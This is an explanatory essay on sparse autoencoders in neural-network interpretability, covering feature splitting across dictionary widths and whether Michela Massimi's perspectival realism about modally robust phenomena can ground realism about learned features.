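# Modally robust phenomena and realism about neural network features

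## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and feature splitting

A feature, in research on artificial neural networks, is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic", that a network detects and uses to produce its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features to help explain trained networks by their inner workings. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that represents the first network's internal state as a short list of active units drawn from a large set.

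A researcher chooses the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in advance, and different sizes give different features. A feature that responds to a whole kind of text in a small dictionary may split into several narrower features in a large one. This makes it hard to tell whether the features are parts of the network or products of the tool. Philosophers of science have long argued over similar doubts about electrons and genes. Michela Massimi defends realism about phenomena that many scientific perspectives could reach, rather than about the entities that any single perspective posits. Whether a view like hers helps with neural networks depends a good deal on how sparse autoencoders work.

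### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes an activation vector, a list with one number per artificial neuron. With two neurons, the vector is a point on a plane, and with 512 neurons it is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Many neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic examined a small language model and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

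A better guess is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. This is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this sum as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the activation vector, the columns of $A$ are the feature directions, and $z(x)$ is the list of strengths, nearly all of which are zero.

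*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image network. Adding the network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball gave something close to its vector for one picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the raw pixels of two pictures gives only a blur. Such evidence supports the claim that many features are directions. It gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that everything in the activations is a sum of such features, and much of the dispute over realism depends on that stronger claim.

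A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more than 512 properties of text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

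Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference: directions that are not perpendicular overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, which keeps interference low. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

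Recovering features from superposition involves more unknowns than equations. For example, infinitely many combinations of five directions add up to the same point on a plane. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing showed that the original combination can often be recovered if only a few of its entries are nonzero. A tool for finding features in superposition therefore needs more directions than the space has dimensions ("overcomplete") and must use only a few of them at a time (sparse).

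### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, turns it into $m$ numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}},$$

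and, leaving aside an auxiliary term that some versions need, the loss that training makes as small as possible as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first equation is the encoder. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each of the $m$ activations $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by its own column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. A *latent* is one unit of the autoencoder, with its activation and its column. The column is the latent's *decoder direction*, the full set of latents is the *dictionary*, and the number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary's *width*.

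The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, usually the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser description. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

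Width therefore controls how many directions are available, while $\lambda$ or $k$ controls how many can be active at once. Researchers report this second number, the *sparsity level*, as $k$ or as an average called L0. Width and sparsity level can vary largely independently. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. From the narrowest (768 latents) to the widest (98,304), the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but the average number of active latents rose only from about 35 to 44.

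The autoencoder's loss does not measure how the network later uses its activations. The autoencoder learns a latent because it helps reconstruct activation vectors, and determining whether the network uses that latent requires separate experiments.

A small numerical example shows how the settings interact. A network has two neurons, and its dictionary has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network uses the first direction for "blue" and the second for "square", and its activation vector for a picture of a blue square is (1.3, 1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with each direction, which gives 1.3, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only the largest value, so the reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648), with a negligible squared error of 0.0064.

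Without the third latent, the dictionary's best reconstruction at $k = 1$ is (0, 1.6), which has an error of 1.69, but at $k = 2$ it still reconstructs the vector exactly.

Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, describing a blue square exactly with the "blue" and "square" latents gives a loss of 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.6) = 0.29. Describing it slightly inexactly with the third latent alone gives 0.0064 + 0.1 × 2.06, or about 0.21. If blue squares are common, training therefore lowers the loss by giving them their own latent, even though the original network has no separate direction for blue squares. Leask and colleagues use a larger version of the example, with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a wide one might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

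### Latents are not yet features

Many papers use "feature" both for the latent and for whatever in the network the latent is meant to capture. Using one word for both assumes that latents match something in the network, which ought to need evidence. Here a latent is a unit of the dictionary, and a feature is a unit that the network itself has, if it has any. In the example, "blue" is both a latent and a feature, while "blue square" is a latent that matches no feature.

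Features are surprisingly hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, including an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second includes only properties that humans understand, so it excludes any that a network may have discovered and we haven't. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

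Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" is also ambiguous between something inside the model, such as a direction, and a property of the input, such as being a curve. They call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The distinction matters when comparing dictionaries of different widths, since their features could have the same contents but different vehicles.

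### How the base64 latent split

The best-known case of units changing with width comes from Bricken and colleagues (2023). They studied 512 neurons in a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They trained sparse autoencoders of several widths on eight billion activation vectors from these neurons, then inspected the latents one by one.

In the dictionary with 512 latents, exactly one latent was for base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together seemed to cover the same tokens. One responded more to letters within base64 and another to digits.

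The third latent responded to base64 strings that encode ASCII, that is, ordinary readable text. The researchers worked this out only after noticing how strongly it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples all contained stretches that decode to ASCII, and none of the strongest examples for the other two did. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern *feature splitting*.

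The narrower latents differed in their effects as well as their triggers. The digit latent gave much less support than the letter latent to the prediction that a digit would come next. Bricken and colleagues traced this to tokenization, because two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, but it is real in the sense that it affects the model's predictions.

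Broad latents split into narrower ones as a dictionary widens, but Bricken and colleagues found that latents also merge, so the pattern is not a simple tree. Leask and colleagues confirmed this and found that some latents in a wider dictionary have no counterpart in a narrower one. For example, their dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the dictionary of 768. Other latents seem to be compounds. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into components for science, famous people and Germany, among others. They concluded that no single width yields a list of units that is unique, complete and indivisible.

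In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) attributes to the loss the fact that the broad "base64" latent disappears instead of remaining alongside one for "base64 that encodes ASCII". He proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active *only* when another is. The ASCII latent would be active only when the general base64 latent was, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. As with the blue square, one latent that combines the general and specific directions gives a lower loss than two latents active together. Splitting would therefore happen even if the network did have a general base64 feature, so Dorrell denies that splitting shows that networks lack hierarchies. He also shows that if the dictionary is widened without limit under this loss, the categories get finer until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent and the dictionary no longer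 summarises the data.

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about width. They trained TopK dictionaries, from 512 to 131,072 latents wide, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At width 512, one latent activated on at least 88% of the inputs with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the nearest equivalent still activated on all of the "ah" inputs but only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and a new latent covered most of "ab", as in ordinary splitting. But at the largest widths, a latent for the general prefix "a" returned. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrow dictionaries as many active latents as the widest ones, the dip in the general latent's coverage disappeared, so they suggest that splitting is mostly a symptom of too strict a sparsity level. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) had already attributed incorrect latents to a wrongly chosen L0.

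These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods penalize activation differently. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activation, so combining a general latent with a specific one always reduces the penalty. TopK imposes no penalty until $k$ latents are active. Bricken and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, so Dorrell's explanation applies to the base64 case. On either account, the units a researcher gets depend on settings that have nothing to do with the network.

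### Realism and instrumentalism about features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of minds, scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and our best theories give us knowledge of it. A realist about features correspondingly holds that a network has certain features whether or not anyone trains a dictionary on it, that a claim such as "this model has a base64 feature" is literally true or false, and that work with sparse autoencoders can help us find out which.

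Instrumentalists traditionally treat talk of unobservable things as a tool for predicting or organizing observations. An instrumentalist about features judges latents by how well they help predict or change what a network does, and holds that there is no further question of whether the network "really" contains them.

This debate differs from the older one about protons, which nobody can see, because every number inside a neural network can be inspected. The dispute is over whether one way of grouping those numbers belongs to the network more than the others do. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, which narrower dictionaries summarise more coarsely. Williams and colleagues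 doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. In their view, splitting is a problem only for those who assume that one does, and biologists don't need that assumption, since they study cells and organs without calling either more real.

Even if the units change with dictionary width, the network's weights and its activations on any given text do not. But those are the raw numbers that the dictionaries were supposed to interpret. The base64 case suggests more specifically what stays the same. The wider dictionary's three latents jointly covered the strings that the one broad latent had covered, and the letter and digit latents raised the probability of largely the same next tokens. When Bricken and colleagues mapped the decoder directions from all three widths together, the base64 latents lay close to one another.

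## Massimi's account of phenomena as stable events

Philosophers of science distinguish the records a particular instrument produces from the phenomenon those records are evidence for, and they expect the phenomenon to persist when the instrument changes. The distinction applies to cases like the base64 latents, where the units change and something else stays much the same. Massimi bases the realism of her book *Perspectival Realism* (2022) on a version of this distinction.

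### Data and phenomena

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) drew the distinction to oppose the common view that scientific theories explain what we observe. One of their examples is the melting point of lead. A chemist who repeatedly melts the same sample, using the same thermometer, gets slightly different readings, which are the data. Each reading depends on the purity of the lead, the workings of the thermometer, the gap between the sensor and the metal, and how quickly the chemist notices the melting. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the mean is a good estimate of the true melting point, about 327 °C, even if no single reading equals it. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why a particular reading came out a little high.

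The same phenomenon can be detected in many experimental set-ups, each of which produces its own data. In 1973 physicists detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction in which a neutrino can strike a nucleus and remain a neutrino, with no exchange of electric charge. At the European laboratory CERN, the evidence was roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks in a bubble chamber. At the American laboratory NAL, it was 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors in the crucial run. Photographs and electronic records are prone to different errors, so an error common to both is unlikely. Bogen and Woodward would suspect an artifact if an effect appeared in only one very specialised kind of data or varied greatly with the details of the procedure.

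In *Data and Phenomena*, Woodward (1989) likewise looked for stable, recurrent features that do not depend on any single detection technique. Both philosophers take phenomena to be part of the natural order, not merely part of our way of describing it. They count many sorts of things as phenomena, including objects, events, processes and states.

### McAllister's objection

If phenomena show up as patterns in data, someone has to pick out the right patterns, and McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argued that nothing in the data does this. Any data set is the sum of a pattern and a remainder, which he calls noise. It is also the sum of a different pattern and a different remainder, and so on without end:

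$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x) = B(x) + R_B(x) = \dots$$

Suppose five readings of lead's melting point are 327.4, 327.6, 327.5, 327.3 and 327.7 °C. A flat line at 327.5 misses some of them by up to 0.2. A fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five, and infinitely many other curves fit better than the line but worse than the polynomial. Bogen and Woodward assume that the flat line is the phenomenon. But a scientist studying how the melting point varies with air pressure or a magnetic field would want a different curve.

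McAllister argued that Woodward's requirements of stability, generality and some simplicity don't determine which patterns count as phenomena, because infinitely many patterns meet them. A limit on noise would leave fewer patterns, but an investigator would have to choose the limit. He concluded that investigators stipulate which ones count.

McAllister (2026) goes further in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, arguing that if any pattern in data corresponds to a structure in the world, all of them do. His best example is the height of the sea surface. Oceanographers find an ellipsoid in the measurements, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and attribute it to the Earth's rotation. In the same measurements they find broad hills and valleys, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka, and attribute these to uneven gravity. They also find small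 regional differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, and attribute these to tides, currents, wind and other local causes.

The example supports the claim that one data set can contain several real patterns at different scales. The ellipsoid is no less real because a more complicated surface follows the measurements more closely. The example gives much weaker support to the claim that *all* patterns are equally real. Scientists can study the Earth's rotation and gravity without measuring the sea, whereas nothing outside the five readings supports the polynomial, which would very probably fail to fit a sixth. McAllister answers that a larger data set also contains infinitely many patterns. That is true, but most patterns written down before the new data came in will fail to fit them.

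Other philosophers have answered him differently. Apel (2011) rejects the premise that phenomena are patterns in data sets. Brading suggests in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism* that realists can meet the challenge without assuming from the start that the world has only one correct ontology.

Massimi's position lies between McAllister's and that of Bogen and Woodward. In an earlier paper she questioned some of Bogen and Woodward's assumptions and offered a Kantian alternative, on which we know things only as objects of possible experience. So inquirers contribute something to every phenomenon, but they can't create one by choosing a pattern. There must also be an event in nature whose features depend on one another in a lawlike way, no matter who investigates it.

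### The definition

Massimi defines phenomena as "stable events indexed to a particular domain of inquiry" and adds that they are "modally robust across a variety of perspectival data-to-phenomena inferences". Most of these terms need explaining.

Massimi counts only events as phenomena, not objects, structures or facts, although Bogen and Woodward would have allowed some of these. Her examples include the bending of cathode rays, the decay of the Higgs boson, the electrolysis of water and the pollination of flowers. The electron and the Higgs boson themselves are not phenomena in this sense.

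The reference to a *domain of inquiry* limits which events are candidates for phenomena. Many events take place in any laboratory, but only some of them are candidates for a phenomenon of physics. The domain does not affect what happens in those events.

An event is stable, in Massimi's sense, if some of its features depend on others in a lawlike way, as the path of a cathode ray depends on the ray's electrical nature and on the magnetic field. The event need not last long, so the decay of a Higgs boson is stable even though the boson decays almost as soon as it forms. Ritchie's (2023) *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* gives examples of several kinds of dependency. Global warming depends causally on greenhouse gas emissions, the numbers of particles in a nucleus explain its stability, and children's difficulties with reading are statistically related to difficulties with balance.

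Massimi treats lawlikeness as basic rather than deriving it from hidden essences or powers. She also separates it from the official laws of a science. A community decides which generalisations to call laws partly by its standards of simplicity and strength, which change over time, but those standards don't affect whether cathode rays bend in a magnetic field.

The *inferences* run from data to phenomena and are perspectival because each relies on the resources of a particular community. For Massimi, a scientific perspective is the actual practice of a scientific community at a given time. It includes the community's knowledge claims, the experimental, theoretical and technological means it uses to reach them, and the principles it uses to justify those means. This is much broader than a point of view or a single model.

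Finally, *modally* refers to what could happen as well as what does happen. A modally robust phenomenon could occur under many experimental, theoretical and modelling circumstances, and different communities could infer it from different data.

### What nature supplies and what inquirers supply

The definition contains two tiers of modality, and Massimi's realism depends on distinguishing them. In her view, stability belongs to nature, and stable events would be the same if humans had never developed any scientific perspectives.

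Massimi calls modal robustness a secondary quality. Philosophers traditionally use this term for properties such as colour, which depend on both an object and a perceiver. A tomato looks red because of how its skin reflects light and how human eyes respond. Similarly, modal robustness depends on a stable event, on data that provide evidence of its stability, and on communities that can infer that stability from the data.

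A stable event can therefore exist without being a phenomenon. For example, certain atomic nuclei were unusually stable for billions of years before anyone could infer it. Agreement among communities is also not enough for a phenomenon, since without a stable event there is nothing for them to have inferred correctly.

When several communities identify the same event in different ways, that is good evidence of a lawlike dependency. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence that there is none, because they may lack the data or methods to find it.

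### Nuclear stability

Massimi's case study of the atomic nucleus shows how the parts of the definition fit together. A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, and some combinations last indefinitely while others decay. Nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 and 82, are exceptionally stable.

Much of the early evidence came from people who were not studying nuclei. In Ritchie's account, meteorologists in the early twentieth century sent up balloons in many places to find out what the atmosphere was made of. They found that the percentage of each gas in the troposphere, the lowest layer, was the same at every altitude. Other scientists analysed rocks and meteorites, using methods such as X-ray crystallography, and found that nuclei with particular numbers of neutrons were abundant in both. Together, these results supported a consistent pattern of abundances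 across very different environments.

The physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer also came to the magic numbers through abundances. In her Nobel lecture, *The Shell Model*, she describes working with Edward Teller on the origin of the elements. Neither their theory nor any other reasonable theory on which nuclear properties vary smoothly could explain why a few nuclei were so abundant. Those nuclei all had either 50 or 82 neutrons. She inferred that their extra stability had played a part in the formation of the elements. Walter Elsasser had already remarked on such numbers in 1933.

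Counts of stable nuclei support the same conclusion. Seven stable nuclei have 82 neutrons, more than for any other neutron number, and five have 50. Tin, which has 50 protons, has ten stable isotopes, the most of any element.

Physicists' models of the nucleus conflicted with one another much more than the data did. One model treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid, in which each nucleon interacts strongly with its neighbours. Niels Bohr argued that these interactions made it impossible to assign each nucleon its own energy and angular momentum. The shell model does assign them. It places nucleons in energy levels, much as chemists do with electrons in atoms, and predicts extra stability when a group of levels is full. Its early versions yielded the magic numbers 2, 8 and 20 but failed for the higher ones.

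Mayer and Hans Jensen repaired the model with spin-orbit coupling, an effect that makes a nucleon's energy depend on whether its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. In a simple version of the model without this effect, successive shells hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 neutrons, so they are full at totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Spin-orbit coupling lowers the energy of ten of the 30 places in the fifth shell so much that they join the fourth, which is then full at 40 + 10 = 50. Twelve of the 42 places in the sixth shell join the fifth in the same way, and it is then full at 70 + 12 = 82.

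Physicists still kept the other models. Inglis (1969), in *Nuclear models*, lists the spherical shell, the deformed shell, "infinite nuclear matter" and the droplet as simplifications, each useful in appropriate circumstances. They can't all be right as literal descriptions. Philosophers call this kind of conflict the problem of inconsistent models, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* presents it as a threat to realism. Realists take a theory's success as a sign of its truth, but several successful theories seem to contradict one another.

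The stability of a nucleus with 82 neutrons does not depend on how physicists resolve that conflict. They can infer it from meteorites, isotope counts and the shell model. Even theories on which nuclear properties vary smoothly help to reveal it, because the magic nuclei are exceptions to them. Massimi takes this stability to be the phenomenon, which physicists use the models to infer.

### Models as inferential blueprints

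Massimi avoids the problem of inconsistent models by denying that a good model has to match its target feature by feature. She compares models to architects' blueprints. Carpenters, joiners and masons consult the same blueprint, and each infers from it what to do next. The blueprint may distort the house, and people revise the blueprint as they build. Similarly, as Ritchie explains, urban planners might use a climate model to prepare for floods, while climate scientists use it to see where they need a better account of clouds.

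Inferences from a model are conditional. For example, a physicist supposes that the nucleus is as the shell model depicts it and infers that nuclei with magic numbers will be stable. Massimi holds that such a conclusion contains an unspoken "may" or "can". At this stage, the physicist has only explored a possibility.

The work of other communities then tests the shell model's conclusions. They agree with the abundances that geologists and chemists had measured, and later nuclear models retain spin-orbit coupling. Once a conclusion has passed, physicists can assert it without first supposing the shell model. They can say that a nucleus with 82 neutrons *would* be unusually stable, and someone who thinks that shells are a convenient fiction can accept this claim.

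Traditional realists can also cite this case, because spin-orbit coupling is part of the shell model's explanation and survived along with the phenomenon it explained. They would take this as a sign that the model got part of the nucleus right. Massimi can reply that what survived is another lawlike dependency, between a nucleon's energy and the direction of its spin, and that she need not accept the rest of the model. But if so, the boundary between a phenomenon and the theory behind it is less sharp than her examples of bending rays suggest.

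### Why Massimi declines realism about unobservable entities

Massimi wants scientific realism to explain how communities with different histories and methods come to have reliable knowledge. Realists have often defended the existence of unobservable things such as electrons, but she thinks this is the wrong place to begin and would leave questions of existence to scientists. She argues that humans have no privileged access to a realm of essences, dispositions and unobservable entities behind the phenomena.

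The history of the electron provides a further reason. We remember J. J. Thomson as its discoverer, but he called it a "corpuscle" and believed that corpuscles were the end points of "Faraday tubes" in a field. Physicists soon adopted a different account of electric charge, which grew out of Max Planck's work on radiation. Anyone who had believed in corpuscles exactly as Thomson described them would have been wrong, but their belief that cathode rays bend would have needed no correction.

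This argument does not refute realism about electrons. Realists can reply that Thomson was talking about electrons all along, though he had some false beliefs about them, and that the rays bend *because* they consist of charged particles. But the argument does favour caution when scientists' descriptions of an entity keep changing while the effect stays the same, which is roughly the situation with base64 latents.

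Massimi also accepts that there are electrons. Potochnik's critical notice of the book, also titled *Perspectival Realism*, quotes Massimi's description of a world "teeming" with them. On Massimi's account, "electron" names an open-ended grouping of phenomena that scientists have put together over time and may still revise.

### Is it still realism?

In *Small-r realism*, the philosopher John Norton (2026) classes perspectival realism as a form of antirealism, because he thinks it implies that science cannot, even in principle, reach objective truth. He mainly criticises Ronald Giere, whose 2006 book shaped the current debate and whose work Massimi draws on. Giere compared scientific knowledge to colour vision, which depends on the human visual system. He held that astronomers who observe a galaxy with both optical and radio telescopes still know it only from one perspective or the other.

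Norton's counterexample to Giere's view is the collision of two neutron stars that astronomers detected on 17 August 2017. They picked up gravitational waves for about 100 seconds, then a burst of gamma rays, and then X-ray, ultraviolet, optical, infrared and radio signals over the following weeks. From these signals they inferred that two neutron stars had merged in a particular galaxy. Norton argues that, on Giere's view, they could claim only a merger in the gravitational-wave perspective, a merger in the X-ray perspective and so on.

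This criticism has force against Giere but much less against Massimi's book, because she holds that a claim is true if it corresponds to the way the world is. On her account, only the justification of a claim is perspectival. Truth is not relative to a perspective, and there are no "perspectival facts". Different communities can therefore check one another's claims and keep those that hold up. The astronomers of 2017 did something very similar, and the merger even looks like a good example of a phenomenon in her sense, an event that scientists inferred from several kinds of data.

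Norton does have some evidence from Massimi's own writing. He quotes a 2018 passage in which she denies that there can be "an objective, unique, true description of the way the world is". He also attributes to her a notion of truth that varies with context, citing both the 2018 work and the book. The quoted sentence is compatible with many objective truths, as long as no single description contains them all, but Norton's different reading is understandable. The book's opening chapter is much clearer and deserves more weight in a fair assessment.

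Some reviewers of the book object from the other direction. They accept that Massimi is a realist about lawlike dependencies, but point out that she describes these as independent of perspective. They argue that the parts of her view that do depend on perspective, such as modal robustness, would suit an antirealist just as well, so her view is realist only where it is not perspectival. Ritchie has a related worry. If nature already contains lawlike dependencies, it would be simpler to hold that communities discover aspects of them than to make the modality of phenomena depend on inquirers.

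Massimi can accept most of the reviewers' description. She argues that the realist is committed to stable events, and that perspectives explain how anyone comes to know them. A view can consistently be realist about the world and perspectival about knowledge. The two parts are also connected, because modal robustness depends partly on stable events. An antirealist who adopted the notion of modal robustness would therefore have to accept stable events too.

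Ritchie's question is harder to answer. If modal robustness only measures how well placed we are to infer a dependency, it adds nothing to what exists, and "phenomena" may be an unnecessary category. Modal robustness is valuable as evidence, because nobody can inspect a lawlike dependency directly and researchers have to judge whether they have found one by how many independent ways they can infer it.

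One of Potochnik's main concerns is how independent those routes are. Massimi defines perspectives so broadly, with their own methods and standards of justification, that Potochnik wonders how often communities negotiate across them. Perhaps the successful cases involve communities that already share a good deal. If so, the differences between perspectives may contribute less to knowledge than Massimi supposes. The doubt is more serious for sparse autoencoders, because two dictionaries of different widths usually come from the same kind of training on the same network's activations, whereas a meteorologist with a balloon and a chemist with a meteorite share little equipment.

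Potochnik also questions whether communities converge. She cites Helen Longino's study of research on human aggression, in which behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists each define aggression differently, to suit their own tools and aims. They may have no reason to settle on one definition. Scientists can sort the same phenomena into categories that cut across one another, and each scheme can serve its purpose. Potochnik therefore proposes a more modest realism that keeps modally robust phenomena and the patterns they exhibit but drops the expectation that the phenomena fall into a single set of natural kinds.

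## What it takes for a phenomenon to be robust across dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder does not change the original network, whether the dictionary has 512 latents or 131,072. Every fact about the network, such as its number of layers, therefore stays true when the dictionary's width changes. If robustness required only this, every truth about the network would be robust, and a realist could win the argument without examining any dictionary.

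In Massimi's terms, this triviality comes from confusing stability with modal robustness. The way a network processes base64 is stable because it does not depend on who investigates it. It is also modally robust if inquirers could infer it from varied data by varied methods. One dictionary may give good grounds for that inference while another gives none, so robustness across dictionaries should mean that each dictionary in a stated range supports an inference to the same phenomenon.

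Nobody seems to have published an application of Massimi's account to sparse dictionaries, so applying it here extends her view. She might not accept the extension, because she takes a perspective to be the practice of a whole community, with its own standards of justification, and a dictionary is only one product of such a practice.

### A definition

Let $P$ be a claim about the network, such as "this network treats base64 digits differently from base64 letters". Let $R$ be a range of training set-ups, each with its own width, sparsity level, autoencoder design and training text. Let $I$ be a procedure for examining a dictionary and deciding whether it supports $P$. Training also starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, so write $D_{r,s}$ for the dictionary that set-up $r$ produces from seed $s$. Then $P$ is robust across $R$ if, for every $r$ in $R$,

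$$\Pr_s\big[\,I(D_{r,s})\ \text{supports}\ P\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small failure rate.

The procedure has to use the dictionary. Counting the network's layers gives the same answer for every dictionary only because it doesn't use any of them. The procedure also has to be able to fail, so that if $P$ were false of the network, it would usually not support $P$. Searching until you find a latent that someone could call base64 would not qualify.

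Robustness depends just as much on the range of dictionaries considered. Hardly any phenomenon is robust across a range that includes dictionaries with a single latent, while nearly every phenomenon is robust if the range covers only two neighbouring widths. A researcher can reasonably exclude dictionaries that reconstruct activations badly, because they are poor instruments. But excluding every dictionary that fails to show the phenomenon guarantees that the phenomenon will appear robust.

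Sparsity level is the difficult case because Peng and colleagues predict stable latents only when the level is about right, and nobody knows the right level in advance. If every failure could be blamed on a wrong level, the prediction would be untestable, so testing it requires a separate sign that the level is wrong. Peng and colleagues point to one such sign, which is that the decoder directions of related latents tend to stay correlated when the level is too strict.

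The definition covers every dictionary that the set-ups *could* produce, most of which researchers will never train. Calling a phenomenon robust is therefore a modal claim, not a summary of past results. Before asking how anyone could support such a claim, we need a way to tell whether the same phenomenon appears in two dictionaries.

### When two latents count as the same

The usual method compares decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

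$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers commonly count two latents as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold is a convention, but it does rule out coincidence. In 512 dimensions, according to Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. Even the best of 100,000 random directions would almost never exceed 0.25.

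A greater danger is that latents with related but different meanings will match. In the earlier example, the "blue", "square" and "blue square" latents had directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between "square" and "blue square" is 0.8, so the usual rule counts them as the same latent, although one is active on all squares and the other only on blue ones.

Matching also isn't transitive, though sameness should be. A latent that mixed "blue" and "square" equally would have a cosine of 0.71 with each and would match both, even though they are perpendicular to each other.

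Another method compares when latents are active, using the Pearson correlation of their activations over some set of inputs. The same example shows that the two methods can disagree. The activation vector (1.3, 1.6) equals 1.3 × "blue" plus 1.6 × "square", but it also equals 0.1 × "blue" plus 2 × "blue square". Two autoencoders with identical decoder directions could therefore each reconstruct this input perfectly with two active latents, with the "square" latent active in only one of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that some dictionaries are compatible with more than one encoder in this way.

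Latents in two dictionaries can also be active on the same inputs but have different directions. Suppose one feature is present whenever another is, as the prefix "a" is whenever the prefix "ab" is. Let the direction for "a" be (1, 0) and the direction for "ab" be (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary can instead store "ab" as (−0.4, 0.8) if it makes the "a" latent correspondingly more active on "ab" inputs. Peng and colleagues show that this change leaves both latents active on exactly the same inputs as before. But the cosine between the old and new "ab" directions is only 0.45, so a comparison of directions finds no match.

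A researcher must also decide whether several latents may share a partner. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other, even if that latent already has a partner. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner. Peng and colleagues use two kinds. A *maximum* matching forms as many pairs above the threshold as possible, and an *exclusive* matching accepts only pairs in which neither latent had any other candidate.

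Suppose a broad base64 latent in a small dictionary is similar to three more specific latents in a larger one. Maximum matching pairs it with one of the three, and exclusive matching leaves it unmatched. Many-to-one matching from the larger dictionary to the smaller one matches all three to the broad latent, which hides the split.

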